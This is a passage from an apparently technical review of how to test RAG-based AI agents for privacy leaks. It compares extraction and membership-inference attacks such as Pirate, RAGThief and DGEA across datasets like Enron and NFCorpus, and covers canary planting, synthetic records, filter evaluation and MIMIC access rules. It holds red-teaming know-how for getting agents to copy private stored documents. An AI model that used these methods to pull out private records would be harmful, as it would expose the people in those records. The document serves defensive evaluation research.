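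One of the paper's examples shows how much general knowledge an agent mixes into its answers. An agent using HealthCareMagic answered a question about heart failure in ten sentences. Three drew on a woman's message about her husband's illness and had similarity scores of 0.25 to 0.47. The other seven scored between 0.52 and 0.84, and most were standard medical advice. A tester who compared the whole answer with stored medical dialogues could easily have counted some of that advice as leaked.

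The method's main weakness is that a low score shows only that the ordinary model didn't mention something on this occasion. The model may still know it. In another example, an agent using Natural Questions was asked about the United States and added two sentences about the conflict over Kashmir, taken from a fetched passage. They scored only 0.13, so the method correctly traced them to the knowledge base, but most language models could describe that conflict if asked.

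Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method works less well when the ordinary model already knows the stored content. They argue that this doesn't matter, because such content is public and revealing it harms nobody. That argument is mostly reasonable for an attacker looking for secrets, but a tester who uses Wikipedia as a stand-in could miss passages that the agent took from the knowledge base. The argument also doesn't cover private details that reached the training data without anyone's permission, as some Enron employees' phone numbers did.

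### Memorised emails in a RAG conversation

Khaderi and colleagues instead wanted to measure how much a RAG system reveals from its model's training data, so they had to exclude anything that came from the prompt. Their knowledge base held 200,000 Wikipedia passages. They extracted 168,202 email addresses and 23,878 phone numbers from the Enron emails and confirmed that none appeared in the Wikipedia text.

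The attacker then held ten-turn conversations with the system. Khaderi and colleagues counted an address or phone number only if it matched an Enron item exactly and was absent from everything the model had received at that turn, including the fetched passages, the earlier conversation and the attacker's message. Excluding addresses in the attacker's message mattered a lot because, in the main experiment, the attacker began with the opening words of a real email, which contained 3.9 Enron addresses on average.

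Between 29% and 53% of the matches in that experiment were already in the model's input. For GPT-J-6B, which had the highest share, counting these matches would have more than doubled the apparent amount of memorised data. Tests of private knowledge bases can overcount leaks in the same way if they include names that the agent only repeated from the attacker's question.

The rule works well for finding memorised data because the model can't have copied an item that is absent from the input. It can't simply be reversed, because the model may have either copied or remembered an item that appears in a fetched passage. Only a run without the passage can separate the two.

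Some items that passed the test may still have been guesses. Most of the addresses had the form first.last@enron.com, so a model that saw a name could construct the address. When the system used retrieval and kept the whole conversation, 42% to 54% of the counted addresses could have come from names or other words already visible. Phone numbers are stronger evidence of memory. Someone who knew the first six digits and guessed the other four would find a real Enron number 4% to 7% of the time, while 21% to 41% of the numbers the models produced were real.

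The study also found that switching off retrieval can increase how much a model discloses from memory, so a tester should remove the record instead. When the system kept no conversation history, Pythia-12B disclosed an average of 1.87 memorised items per conversation without retrieval and 0.33 with it. The retrieved Wikipedia passages contained no Enron data, and random Wikipedia passages of the same length produced 91% to 99.5% of the reduction across the three models. Retrieval therefore seems to have reduced disclosure mainly by adding other text to the prompt.

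If a tester used the run without retrieval to estimate how much Pythia-12B has memorized, the estimate would be almost six times too high for a system that always has passages in its prompt. Subtracting it would hide real leaks. The removed-record control avoids most of this error because the system still fetches other passages.

With retrieval on, the models also disclosed 3.6 to 4.9 times as many items when they could see the full conversation as when the system cleared it after each turn. Keeping one previous turn brought disclosure back to about the full-history level. Runs with and without the record should therefore use the same history setting, and an attack that takes several turns needs a control of the same length.

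These three models are old and small, and their developers did not train them to follow instructions or refuse requests. Current chat models may reveal much less of their training data. The effects will probably differ in size in current models, but the reason for keeping the prompts alike still applies.

### What the attacker model knows

The removed-record control does not correct for an attacker's prior knowledge of the data, because both runs use the same targeted query. An attacker model with prior knowledge of a particular trading scheme discussed in the Enron emails can ask about that scheme and make the system fetch the right messages. The resulting leaks do come from the knowledge base, but an attacker facing an unfamiliar company would have found fewer.

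It is fair for a simulated attacker to know the subject of a knowledge base. Anyone attacking a hospital's assistant can list common diseases, and Chen and colleagues' queries for HealthCareMagic do little more than name them. Their Enron queries are less realistic. Some concern insider trading and the manipulation of financial statements, which outsiders associate with Enron only because of its famous collapse. Another asks about updates to a "market penetration prototype", a phrase an outsider would be unlikely to think of.

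Withholding the dataset's name from the attacker model may not help for long. Once an answer mentions Hogwarts, a model that knows the Harry Potter novels can ask about every teacher, spell and classroom in them. An attacker that learns an internal codename from a real company's private data has no such knowledge to draw on and has to ask further questions to learn more.

Zhenting Qi and colleagues avoided this advantage in their Wikipedia test by using old questions written for a different purpose. They note that an attacker who knew something about the collection could write more effective questions. Their design works well for testing whether a model copies whatever it receives, but it probably underestimates how much of the collection a determined attacker could reach.

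To measure the advantage, a tester can run the same attack on a familiar collection and on a newer one of similar size and subject, then compare coverage. Coverage is a better measure than leaked share here because the target model's memory doesn't directly affect which passages the retriever picks. It can affect them indirectly if the attacker builds new queries from earlier answers. Comparing two attacker models, one trained before the collection appeared and one after, is less convincing because the newer model would probably write better queries even if it had never seen the collection.

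### Fair splits for membership tests

In a membership test, contamination usually makes an attack look weaker. If the target model learned a document's contents in training, it will answer questions about the document correctly even when the document is absent from the knowledge base, and the attacker will wrongly conclude that the document is there. A test on well-known abstracts could therefore underestimate the risk to private files.

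Naseh, Peng and colleagues (2025) report signs of this in *Riddle Me This! Stealthy Membership Inference for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. Their attack asks 30 yes-or-no questions about each document, adds a point for each correct answer and subtracts a penalty when the agent says it doesn't know. They tested it on three public collections of scientific and medical abstracts, including NFCorpus. For each collection, they chose 1,000 documents in the knowledge base (members) and 1,000 outside it (non-members).

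On NFCorpus, the attack had an AUC of 0.992 when the agent used Phi-4 and 0.966 when it used Llama 3.1. At a threshold that misidentified only 0.5% of non-members as members, the attack recognised 70.6% of members with Phi-4 but only 20.5% with Llama 3.1. Naseh and colleagues found that Llama could answer several of the questions without any document, which probably explains part of the difference. They also found that Llama sometimes declined to answer those questions when the system supplied irrelevant documents, which is another reason not to use an empty prompt as the baseline.

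Similar documents cause the same kind of error. If a knowledge base holds one abstract on a drug trial, the agent may be able to answer questions about a second abstract on the same trial. Naseh and colleagues removed exact duplicates, then deleted any document with a TF-IDF similarity of 0.95 or more to a non-member. TF-IDF similarity compares the words in two documents and gives more weight to rare ones.

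This filter catches near-identical text but not every related document. False alarms were more likely the more similar a non-member was to something in the knowledge base, even when the two were far from identical. The strict standard's 0.5% limit allows only five false alarms among 1,000 non-members, so five similar documents that passed the filter could determine the threshold for the entire test and ruin the result.

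Differences in how studies filter near-duplicates may be one reason why results at strict limits vary so much. *E-MIA* retested Naseh and colleagues' attack on NFCorpus, again with Llama 3.1. The attack recognised 50.5% of members at the same 0.5% limit, compared with 20.5% in the original study. *E-MIA* removed duplicates but does not describe a filter for near-duplicates like the one Naseh and colleagues used. The set-ups also differed in other ways, including the retriever and the minimum document length. *E-MIA*'s own attack recognised 97.6% of members in its set-up.

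Members and non-members also have to come from the same distribution, so they shouldn't differ in age, source, length or style. If a tester loads HealthCareMagic dialogues as members and uses iCliniq dialogues as non-members, an attack could succeed by recognising each website's style, without learning anything from the agent. Using older articles as members and newer ones as non-members causes the same problem, because the dates and events in an article reveal which group it belongs to. A tester who wants text newer than the model's training should take both groups from the new text.

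Both studies chose their two groups at random from the same collection, which should prevent such differences. A simple check is to train a classifier to tell the groups apart from the documents alone, without the agent's answers. With 2,000 documents, the tester could train it on half and test it on the other half. If the groups don't differ, it should be right about 50% of the time, and accuracy above roughly 53% on the 1,000 test documents suggests that they do. Debeshee Das, Jie Zhang and Florian Tramèr showed the need for this check in 2024, when they found that, on the datasets then in use, methods that never used the model could identify its training data better than the published attacks.

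The tester can also remove the problem altogether by testing every document both in and out of the knowledge base. This takes two knowledge bases, with each document in only one of them. The attacker asks the same questions about the document both times, and the tester compares the two scores. The text and whatever the model remembers about it are the same in both tests, so neither can explain a difference. The tester still needs to watch for near-duplicates, because one may be in the knowledge base that lacks the document.

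## Repeating the test on other datasets

When an agent leaks text from one stand-in dataset, the cause may be the agent or the text. To find out, a tester can run the same attacks on the same system with different text. Two benchmarks published in 2026 do this on a large scale. In both, some findings hold across datasets, while others depend heavily on the dataset used.

### Six attacks on four datasets

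LeakDojo, which Zhang and colleagues released in May 2026, runs six attacks on SciFact, NFCorpus, FiQA and the Enron emails, with 200 queries per attack. The full comparison covers six target models, all released by the end of 2025. The other eight models were tested against all six attacks only on NFCorpus, though some also appear in smaller experiments with other datasets. Each score in the full comparison is an average over three versions of the system: a plain one, one that re-sorts the fetched documents by relevance, and one that also rewrites the user's query before searching.

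Three of the attacks are enough to show how results shift. Pirate, from the study by Di Maio and colleagues, chooses new subjects based on earlier answers. RAGThief builds on text it has already extracted. TGTB, from Zeng and colleagues' 2024 study, is the simplest and draws its queries from a fixed set of web text. The table gives the number of different documents each attack obtained, as a percentage of the maximum possible with 200 queries.

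| Target model | Attack | SciFact | NFCorpus | FiQA | Enron |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Pirate | 52.5 | 50.1 | 64.9 | 88.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | RAGThief | 19.1 | 17.7 | 27.0 | 44.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | TGTB | 37.3 | 37.0 | 66.8 | 72.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Pirate | 12.5 | 14.0 | 57.3 | 6.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | RAGThief | 38.5 | 39.2 | 44.2 | 64.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | TGTB | 1.1 | 0.2 | 8.6 | 0.1 |

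Pirate scored 88.3% on Enron against Gemini 3 Flash, the highest score in the comparison. Against DeepSeek-V3, on the same emails, it scored 6.8%, while RAGThief scored 64.4%. A tester would name Pirate as the attack to defend against if they had only the Gemini results, but would probably ignore it if they had only the DeepSeek results.

The attack that performs best can also change with the dataset. Across the 24 combinations of six models and four datasets, Pirate came first in 13, RAGThief in seven, TGTB in two, and an attack that sends generated questions in two. For four of the six models, the same attack came first on SciFact, NFCorpus and Enron but not on FiQA. o4-mini was the only model for which the same attack came first on all four datasets.

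Some of those changes are too small to mean much. On FiQA, TGTB beat Pirate by 1.9 points against Gemini 3 Flash, and RAGThief beat Pirate by 0.8 points against Qwen3-8B. Zhang and colleagues also ran Pirate five times on NFCorpus at different temperatures, which control how random a model's wording is. It scored 56.5%, 41.1%, 49.7%, 39.4% and 42.5%. They describe the effect of temperature as small. The scores span 17 points but follow no steady trend, so much of that spread is probably ordinary variation between runs. The 57.6-point gap between Pirate and RAGThief on Enron is far larger than that spread.

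Zhang and colleagues conclude that, for a given model, differences between datasets come mainly from how many different documents an attack makes the system fetch. RAGThief's results are consistent with this, since it made DeepSeek-V3 copy text on at least 97% of queries on every dataset. Pirate's results against the same model are an exception. It fetched more of the possible documents on Enron (75.4%) than on FiQA (67.9%), but triggered copying on 12.0% of queries on Enron and 89.7% on FiQA. RAGThief did get DeepSeek-V3 to copy Enron emails, so the model was not refusing to copy emails in general. Whether a model copies seems to depend on the combination of text and attack, and detecting this requires testing more than one attack on more than one dataset.

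### A high score on a small share of the corpus

LeakDojo's main score divides the number of different documents leaked by Q × k, the number of queries times the top-k, as does the combined score that Qi and colleagues use. It is easy to mistake for the share of the knowledge base that leaked, and converting it to that share requires the value of k. LeakDojo's retriever selects ten candidates per query and passes on five, and the published results suggest that k is five. In one run, 1.5% of the 200 queries, or three queries, triggered copying, and the score was 0.3%. If k is five, Q × k is 1,000, so three documents leaked, one per successful query. Several other runs with little leakage have the same ratio.

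Two hundred queries could therefore leak at most 1,000 documents. LeakDojo stores each document whole, so documents and passages are the same here. The table converts Pirate's scores against Gemini 3 Flash.

| Dataset | Documents stored | LeakDojo score | Documents leaked | Leaked share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NFCorpus | 3,633 | 50.1% | 501 | 13.8% |
| SciFact | 5,183 | 52.5% | 525 | 10.1% |
| FiQA | 57,638 | 64.9% | 649 | 1.1% |
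| Enron | 577,401 | 88.3% | 883 | 0.15% |

The datasets' order reverses when they are ranked by leaked share instead of by score. Enron has the highest score but the smallest leaked share, about 1/66 of SciFact's. Setting k to ten would double both the number of documents leaked and the leaked shares, but it would not change the order.

Both columns are correct. LeakDojo's score measures how well each attack used its queries, which is what someone comparing attacks needs to know. The owner of an archive would want to know that 883 emails leaked and more than 576,000 did not. But the score cannot show that Enron is more exposed than SciFact.

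Zhang and colleagues chose 200 queries partly because that number was enough to tell the attacks apart in a trial on NFCorpus with one model. When they ran Pirate for longer, its coverage rose from 30.4% after 500 queries to 83.7% after 6,000. At five documents per query, 6,000 queries could fetch at most 5.2% of the Enron collection.

### Size or subject

The four datasets differ in size as well as subject. TGTB is useful for testing the effect of size because it sends the same kind of query whatever the knowledge base holds. Its retrieval score, the number of different documents fetched as a share of all fetches, was about 37% on the two small datasets, 68% on FiQA and 87% on Enron. On each dataset, the score varied by about four points or less across target models.

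These scores are higher for larger collections. Zhang and colleagues do not test whether size explains the difference, so the comparison below is an inference from their figures. The last column gives the score a retriever would get by picking five documents at random for each of 200 queries.

| Dataset | Documents | TGTB's web text | Questions written for the dataset | Random fetching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
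| NFCorpus | 3,633 | 37.2% | 51.9% | 87.5% |
| SciFact | 5,183 | 37.7% | 82.8% | 91.0% |
| FiQA | 57,638 | 67.7% | 86.5% | 99.1% |
| Enron | 577,401 | 87.4% | Not tested | 99.9% |

A small collection produces more repeats by chance, but chance accounts for a gap of only about 12 points between NFCorpus and Enron, and TGTB's gap is 50 points. TGTB's web text probably matches few research abstracts closely, so many queries fetch the same handful of documents. Enron's half a million emails cover contracts, lunches and football, so far more queries have a close match.

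A separate experiment by Zhang and colleagues supports this explanation. It used questions written for each dataset, which came from the same benchmark collection as the datasets. These questions raised the retrieval score on SciFact from 37.7% to 82.8%, close to FiQA's 86.5%, although FiQA has 11 times as many documents. A small dataset can therefore still get a high score. NFCorpus reached only 51.9%, so something besides size and off-topic questions must limit its score.

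The effects of size and subject can't be fully separated with these four datasets, because the two small ones are research abstracts and the largest is the only one made up of private messages. A tester could separate the two effects by rerunning TGTB on 5,000 emails drawn from Enron. If the score fell to about 37%, size would be the main cause, and if it stayed near 87%, subject would be. Sampling whole mailboxes instead of random emails would keep related emails together.

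Every knowledge base in the Pirates study had 1,000 passages, but coverage still varied. TGTB covered 37.8% of the patient chatbot's passages, 21.4% of the research assistant's and 8.7% of the children's tutor's. The agents also differed in embedding model and top-k, so the variation may not be due to subject matter.

In *On the Privacy of LLMs*, Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026) used a better design for a membership test by changing one factor at a time. Their attack gives the agent part of a document and measures how closely the answer resembles the document. Across datasets with the same number of question-and-answer pairs, the attack's AUC ranged from 0.577 to 0.895, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. When they varied the size of one dataset, the AUC was between 0.472 and 0.536 for sizes up to half the dataset, and 0.690 for the full dataset.

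The choice of dataset and its size both mattered, the choice somewhat more. The effect of size is surprising, because extra documents should give the retriever more chances to fetch the wrong one. This effect may not carry over to extraction, which depends on fetching many documents rather than a particular one. Even so, a tester who loaded half of that dataset to save time would have concluded the attack did not work.

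### Four datasets in one average

Qi and colleagues presented their benchmark in August 2026 at KDD, a data-mining conference. It tests six attacks and four defences on HealthCareMagic, Enron, Harry Potter and Pokémon text, and the main comparison averages the scores over all four datasets.

An average like this gives each dataset equal weight, although Enron has about 400 times as many records as Pokémon. The retrieval scores in the benchmark's two tests in other languages are all multiples of 1/600, which suggests 200 queries that each fetched three passages. If the main comparison used the same settings, an attack could reach at most 46% of the Pokémon entries and 0.1% of the emails.

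Qi and colleagues also tried making each attack's queries less similar to one another. This raised the average retrieval score for each of the six attacks, with no defence and with one that discards weakly related passages. Without a defence, the average for DGEA, which looks for passages unlike those it already has, rose from 60.9% to 67.2%. The average for RAGThief, which the benchmark calls CopyBreak, rose only from 26.5% to 27.7%. The published averages do not show whether this 1.2-point gain reflects a small gain on all four datasets or, for example, a larger gain on three and a loss on the fourth.

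LeakDojo's results differ between datasets in ways that an average across them would hide. One experiment added a step that summarises the fetched documents before the model answers. Averaged over six models, this step cut LeakDojo's main score by 91% on SciFact and 61% on FiQA, but by only 32% on NFCorpus. On NFCorpus, it raised the score for two of the six models, from 4.0% to 7.0% for Kimi-K2 and from 6.8% to 8.0% for DeepSeek-V3. The experiment did not include Enron, so it provides no evidence on private messages.

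Query rewriting also had mixed effects. Zhang and colleagues report that it consistently raised average coverage. With the questions written for each dataset, it raised the retrieval score from about 52% to 69% on NFCorpus and from 84% to about 89% on FiQA, but lowered it from about 83% to 79% on SciFact. The average is therefore not enough reason for an operator with an archive like SciFact to blame query rewriting for a leak.

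DGEA's results also differ between the two benchmarks, probably not because of the datasets. DGEA had the highest average retrieval score in Qi and colleagues' comparison, but in LeakDojo it had the lowest in all 24 combinations of model and dataset, never above 17.1%. Both benchmarks include Enron. Qi and colleagues found that DGEA works well only when the attacker has the same embedding model as the retriever, whereas LeakDojo's attacker does not know how the system is configured. Someone comparing DGEA's results on Pokémon and SciFact across the two papers could easily mistake the effect of these different assumptions for an effect of the text.

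### Whole records, pieces and triplets

The same dataset can produce different results when the tester stores it differently. Qi and colleagues stored HealthCareMagic and Enron in three ways:

- as whole records, such as one email or one consultation
- as fixed-length pieces, each overlapping the next by 20%
- as triplets, which reduce a sentence to two things and the relation between them, such as "Marta Olsen – has – hepatitis B"

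Counting documents would be unfair here, because a triplet holds a few words and a record may hold hundreds. Qi and colleagues instead marked key items of private information and calculated

private items fetched / tokens fetched

Fixed-length pieces had the lowest score for every attack on both datasets, and triplets had much higher scores than whole records. Cutting text at a fixed length breaks up a story, and the overlaps between pieces repeat text. Triplets leave out most uninformative words.

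This is one of the benchmark's more convincing results because the medical dialogues and company emails agree, but it measures private information per token. Suppose three triplets contain 30 tokens and two private facts, while three whole notes contain 600 tokens and six. The triplets score almost seven times higher, although the notes put three times as many private facts in the prompt. The score also covers only what the system fetches, not whether the model would repeat it.

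Storage format is worth varying because the stand-ins are often tidier than the archives they represent. A HealthCareMagic consultation is short enough to store whole, but a hospital would have to split a 50-page patient file. LeakDojo and the main comparison in Qi and colleagues' benchmark both store every document whole. The benchmark's results for fixed-length pieces suggest that splitting the file might reduce the private information retrieved per token.

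### Medical text in Chinese and Vietnamese

LeakDojo tested only English text, which Zhang and colleagues list as a limitation. Qi and colleagues repeated part of their benchmark on Chinese doctor-patient conversations and Vietnamese medical questions and answers. They replaced the retriever's embedding model with a multilingual one and kept the other settings the same. They ran three of the attacks with no defence, with a minimum similarity for retrieved passages, and with an instruction to summarise.

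The minimum similarity had much the same effect in both languages. It roughly halved DGEA's retrieval score on the Vietnamese text and reduced it from 51.0% to 29.0% on the Chinese text. It had little effect on IKEA, an attack that asks natural-sounding questions related to the stored text.

Summarising reduced copying in both languages, but much more on the Vietnamese text than on the Chinese. For an attack that sends random tokens, the copying score fell from 60.7% to 36.1% on the Chinese text (a 41% reduction) and from 100% to 4.2% on the Vietnamese text (96%). For DGEA, the reductions were 61% on the Chinese text and 87% on the Vietnamese.

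Qi and colleagues conclude that attacks and defences behave largely the same way regardless of language. That is fair for the direction of the effects, but not for their size. A hospital that relied on the Vietnamese result might decide that summarising was enough protection, whereas the Chinese result would suggest that it was not.

Something other than language may explain the difference. One dataset consists of conversations and the other of questions and answers, so their layout and length probably differ. The scoring could also matter. Chinese is written without spaces between words, so a word-overlap score depends on how the software divides the text, which Qi and colleagues do not describe. Comparing one dataset with a translated copy of itself would be a cleaner test, because the facts and layout would stay the same.

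### A filter that reacts to the subject

Subject matter especially affects defences that judge what a text is about. Di Maio and colleagues ran Llama Guard 3 on the queries and answers from 300 attacks on each of their three agents. Llama Guard 3 is a 2024 model that labels text as safe or as belonging to one of 14 hazard categories, including privacy. For comparison, they imitated ordinary use by sending the same queries without the instruction to copy stored text.

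| Agent | Ordinary answers flagged | Answers under attack flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Patient chatbot | 97.7% | 96.3% |
| Research assistant | 17.3% | 27.3% |
| Children's tutor | 0% | 2.3% |

The filter flagged 293 of the patient chatbot's 300 ordinary answers, all as specialised advice. In the whole test of about 3,600 queries and answers, it used the privacy label only twice, both times for queries sent to the research assistant during the attack.

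Di Maio and colleagues recorded the labels but did not block any answers. If the system had withheld every flagged answer, a tester who used only the medical dialogues and measured only leakage would have reported that the filter stopped about 96% of the attacker's answers. The same filter would have made the chatbot useless to patients. A tester who used Wikipedia text instead would have found that the filter did not interfere with ordinary users but stopped almost nothing. Neither result would measure how well the filter recognises private information.

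The results differ again for finance posts. Zhang and colleagues ran Llama Guard 3 on FiQA with DeepSeek-V3, and none of the six attacks' scores changed by more than 0.7 points, even though the filter's category for specialised advice includes financial advice. The filter that Coşğun and colleagues used had almost no effect on scientific papers and a larger one on Wikipedia passages, the reverse of the Pirates study. Testers therefore can't assume that a subject is easy or hard for filters in general.

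Running a filter on several datasets exposes this problem only if the tester also sends ordinary questions and records why the filter blocked each answer. This takes little extra work, since Llama Guard already outputs a category with every flag. For a hospital's assistant, the useful comparison is between medical answers with a patient's private details and medical answers without them. HealthCareMagic is poorly suited to that comparison because its makers removed the patients' identities.

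## Using invented, planted or access-controlled records

A tester needs records with patients' names to test whether a hospital's assistant will name a patient, but HealthCareMagic's makers removed the names. The tester can invent records, plant a few invented ones among others, apply for access to real hospital notes, or have a model rewrite private text. Invented text is less realistic, while real notes are subject to many of the legal limits that led testers to use public data.

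### Records invented from scratch

Kim and colleagues built Privasis, their collection of 1.4 million artificial records, without using real records as templates. For each record, a program draws a first name from US Social Security applications, then adds a life event and attributes such as sex and ethnicity. A language model lists documents that might exist about this person and situations that might have produced them. The program picks one of each at random, and the model chooses a format and writes a draft, which might be a bill for psychotherapy.

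First drafts tend to be generic because models favour likely wording over the odd specifics that fill private documents. The model therefore revises each draft up to three times, and a second model judges whether the new version is more specific and realistic. Kim and colleagues found that repeated revision made the records resemble one another, so they also measured whether each version widened the range of meanings in a sample of finished records. A new version replaces the old one if

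α × judge's score + β × change in diversity > 0.5

where α and β set the weight of each part. A model then labels the private details in the finished text, which averages 527 words.

With invented records, unlike with public datasets, the tester knows what the secrets are and can publish a leaked record without exposing anyone. Kim and colleagues checked 100 of the invented people with an AI search tool. The tool returned three exact matches, but each real person's age and contact details were clearly different. A larger automated check of about 1,000 profiles found no real people.

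Models also cannot recall newly generated records from their training data, and a tester can replace the records once later models may have trained on them.

The evidence that the records are realistic is weaker. Seven people read 128 Privasis records and 128 written by humans without knowing which were which. They judged 113 of the artificial records and 111 of the human ones natural and coherent. With samples this small, the true rates could differ by several percentage points in either direction. These criteria also suit polished prose better than hospital notes, since a nurse's abbreviated note can be genuine without being natural or coherent. *De-identification is not enough* (2024), an earlier comparison of real and synthetic clinical notes, reported that researchers had no agreed way to measure the quality of synthetic ones.

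The variety of Privasis, which Kim and colleagues present as a strength, is useful for training models but may be a defect in an extraction test. The average similarity between records was 0.321 for Privasis's health records and 0.654 for MIMIC-III, a collection of real hospital notes. Similar records slow the attack, so it would probably cover more of Privasis than of a real archive of equal size. The similarity gap is much smaller for correspondence, at 0.320 for Privasis's media and communications records and 0.331 for the Enron emails.

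The invented population in Privasis is also odd, with ages, income classes and blood types spread evenly and 95% of the people living in or coming from countries other than the United States. The published method has no step that creates a second document for the same person, so Privasis is a poor choice for testing whether an attacker can assemble a medical history from several notes.

Text written by a model may also be easier for a model to predict. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B wrote 67.9% of Privasis, and a target model from the same family might copy its phrasing more readily or guess a missing detail more often. Kim and colleagues did not test agents for leaks, so the size of any such effect is unknown. A sensible precaution is to generate the records with a model from a developer other than the target model's.

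### Invented bank records and conspicuous names

Lyu and colleagues tested their ALDEN extraction attack on HealthCareMagic, the Enron emails and a synthetic financial dataset from the company Gretel. They call all three "real-world", although they also describe the financial one as synthetic. Kim and colleagues list a Gretel financial dataset, probably the same one, with about 55,900 records averaging 188 words. If Lyu and colleagues loaded all of it, their 250 queries, each retrieving up to three records, could have fetched at most 1.3% of the dataset.

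The attacks' relative performance was similar on the financial records and the emails, which mildly supports using invented records to compare attacks. It is weaker evidence of how much a bank's own files would leak. The Gretel dataset also marks personal identifiers but not other sensitive facts, such as a missed loan payment.

Invented identifiers may also be too easy to spot. In *Surrogate Substitution Preserves PHI Detectability*, Bao, Feng and colleagues (2026) replaced names, dates and other identifiers with values from Faker, a widely used program for generating fake personal data. Three detectors then found 1.7 to 4.0 percentage points more of the identifiers than before. A privacy filter tested on Faker names could therefore look slightly better than it is.

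The true difference may be larger, because many of the "original" identifiers in that experiment were invented. Bao and colleagues work for a company that sells a competing replacement tool, but they report that its replacements were also slightly harder to detect than the originals. Faker also chose ages at random, so a patient's age may not fit the rest of the note.

### Planting a secret

A tester who doubts that a whole invented archive is realistic can add a few invented records to a better one. Researchers often call the planted secret a canary. Suppose a knowledge base holds 10,000 medical notes. The tester could proceed as follows:

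1. Invent 100 patients and give each a random ten-digit record number.
2. Write a note for each patient that matches the surrounding notes in length, layout and abbreviations, with an ordinary illness.
3. Confirm that none of the numbers appears elsewhere in the knowledge base, then add the notes.
4. Run the attack without giving the attacker model any of the planted names or numbers.
5. Search every answer for the numbers, allowing for added spaces or hyphens, and log which planted notes the system fetched.

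Suppose the system fetches 60 of the planted notes and 12 of the numbers appear in its answers. The leaked share is 12% of all the planted notes, or 20% of those that reached the model. Model memory cannot explain the result, since a guess at any one number has a one in ten billion chance of being right.

A diagnosis alone would not work as the secret, because a model can guess a common one such as asthma. The tester has to look for the diagnosis together with the patient's name or number, or use the removed-record control.

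The form of a planted secret affects how realistic the test is and how easily leaks can be detected. *ContextLeak* (2025), an audit of methods for protecting private examples in a model's prompt, used strings of 64 random characters, false statements such as "The sun rises in the west", and strings of 16 rare tokens. A random string is easy to find and almost impossible to guess, but it looks nothing like a patient's details, so a model or filter may treat it differently. A false statement reads more naturally, but an exact search will miss it if the agent rewords it. A record number in an ordinary note is a reasonable compromise.

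Replacing the secret is a useful extra check. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026), which studies secrets in training data, recommends testing with the secret visible, hidden and replaced while keeping the surrounding text the same. In a RAG test, the tester would change only the record number in the note and rerun the query. If the agent answers with the new number, it is reading that number from the note.

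*PrivacyBench* (2025) used planted secrets to test RAG assistants. Without specific privacy instructions, the assistants revealed secrets in 15.80% of targeted conversations on average. The average was 6.32% for GPT-5-Nano, while Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 26.56% when asked directly. The assistants retrieved documents containing secrets 62.80% of the time. If both the 15.80% and 62.80% averages count conversations, the assistants revealed the secret in about a quarter of the conversations where they had retrieved it.

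Searching an agent's answers for a secret will miss leaks that show only in its actions. In *AgentTell* (2026), a browser-using agent reads an invented record during a legitimate task and later faces a choice that the record might influence. For example, it might read a user's transactions and later have to choose a bank. If the choice matches the record, someone watching could infer the secret even though the agent never wrote it down. Testers therefore have to log such agents' actions as well as their text.

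### What zero leaks can establish

Suppose none of the 100 planted secrets appears in the output. If each record had a probability p of leaking, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no leaks would be (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. The largest p that would still produce this result at least 5% of the time is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.0295

If none of 100 planted records leaks, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the leak rate is below about 3%. A single leak raises that limit to about 4.7%. In an archive of a million notes, a 3% leak rate would still expose 30,000 notes. When no records leak, the limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of planted records, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 records.

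The limit applies only to records like those planted, under the same attack and query budget. A hundred planted discharge notes reveal nothing about the leak rate for scanned letters or billing emails. It also depends on three conditions that are easy to overlook:

- **The records have to leak independently.** If the tester puts ten secrets in each of ten email threads and the system always fetches a thread whole, the test has only ten independent cases, and the limit rises to 26%.
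- **The model has to receive the records.** If the system fetched only 30 of the planted notes, the test gave the model 30 chances to leak. The limit on how often it repeats a note it has received is then 9.5%.
- **The search has to recognise a leak.** If it would miss half of all disclosures, the limit doubles to about 6%.

A different attack might also succeed where this one failed. Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, trained secrets into language models and tried every prompt in sets of 4,096. In 30 cases, at least one prompt made the model reveal its secret. A tester who tried only 256 randomly chosen prompts would be expected to find no leak in 41% of those cases. If only one of the 4,096 prompts works, a random sample of 256 will miss it about 94% of the time. That calculation also applies to RAG, but the 41% figure does not,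 because these secrets were in the models' parameters.

Testers can plant records in any archive they can add to, including one in a live product. However, this measures only how often the planted records leak, and a real archive may contain sensitive material that nobody thought to imitate.

### Hospital notes behind an access agreement

The obvious source of realistic medical text is MIMIC, a family of datasets from a Boston hospital. *MIMIC-IV-Note* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2023) contains 331,794 discharge summaries from 145,915 patients and about 2.3 million radiology reports. Unlike HealthCareMagic, it includes the wording clinicians use, the course of each hospital stay and links between a patient's visits. Patients have 2.3 discharge summaries on average, so a tester can measure how much of one person's history an attacker collects.

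In the notes, software replaced every name, date, place and number it recognised as identifying with three underscores. As with HealthCareMagic, a leaked summary may not reveal which patient it describes. The gaps also erase the timing of events. The patients did not agree to publication. The hospital's review board examined and approved the project but waived the requirement for consent.

Another dataset built from hospital notes is emrQA, which contains questions and answers based on real records from another Boston hospital group. Pouplin, Sun and colleagues (2024) used it as a private knowledge base in *Retrieval Augmented Thought Process for Private Data Handling in Healthcare* because, they wrote, developers had deliberately kept it out of model training. They were studying the accuracy of answers rather than leaks. An advantage of emrQA for leak tests is that its questions come with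 answers in the patients' records, which give the tester specific facts to search for.

An access agreement makes contamination less likely but does not rule it out. In *SYNBENCH*, Yidan Sun, Schlegel and colleagues (2025) compared several datasets with a large public collection of web text. An estimated 9.5% of one dataset, a set of patients' posts about drug side effects, overlapped with the public text, even though access to it requires a signed agreement. A tester using emrQA or MIMIC should still run the removed-record control.

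### Which models may see the notes

MIMIC is available through PhysioNet, a repository of medical research data. Applicants must complete training, be approved as credentialed users and sign a data use agreement. Under PhysioNet's licence, users may not share access, may use the data only for scientific research, and must report any identifying information they find.

The main restriction on leak tests concerns hosted models. PhysioNet's *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (2025) states that the agreement prohibits giving third parties access to the data, including by sending it through an API. It strongly recommends models that run on the researcher's own computers. However, it also sets conditions for using a cloud service, which must not retain the data, train on it or allow human review. It warns that a provider's promise of "zero data retention" may not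 be enough. The prohibition is hard to reconcile with these conditions, so keeping everything local is the cautious course. PhysioNet's news page had no newer notice on the subject as of 21 November 2026.

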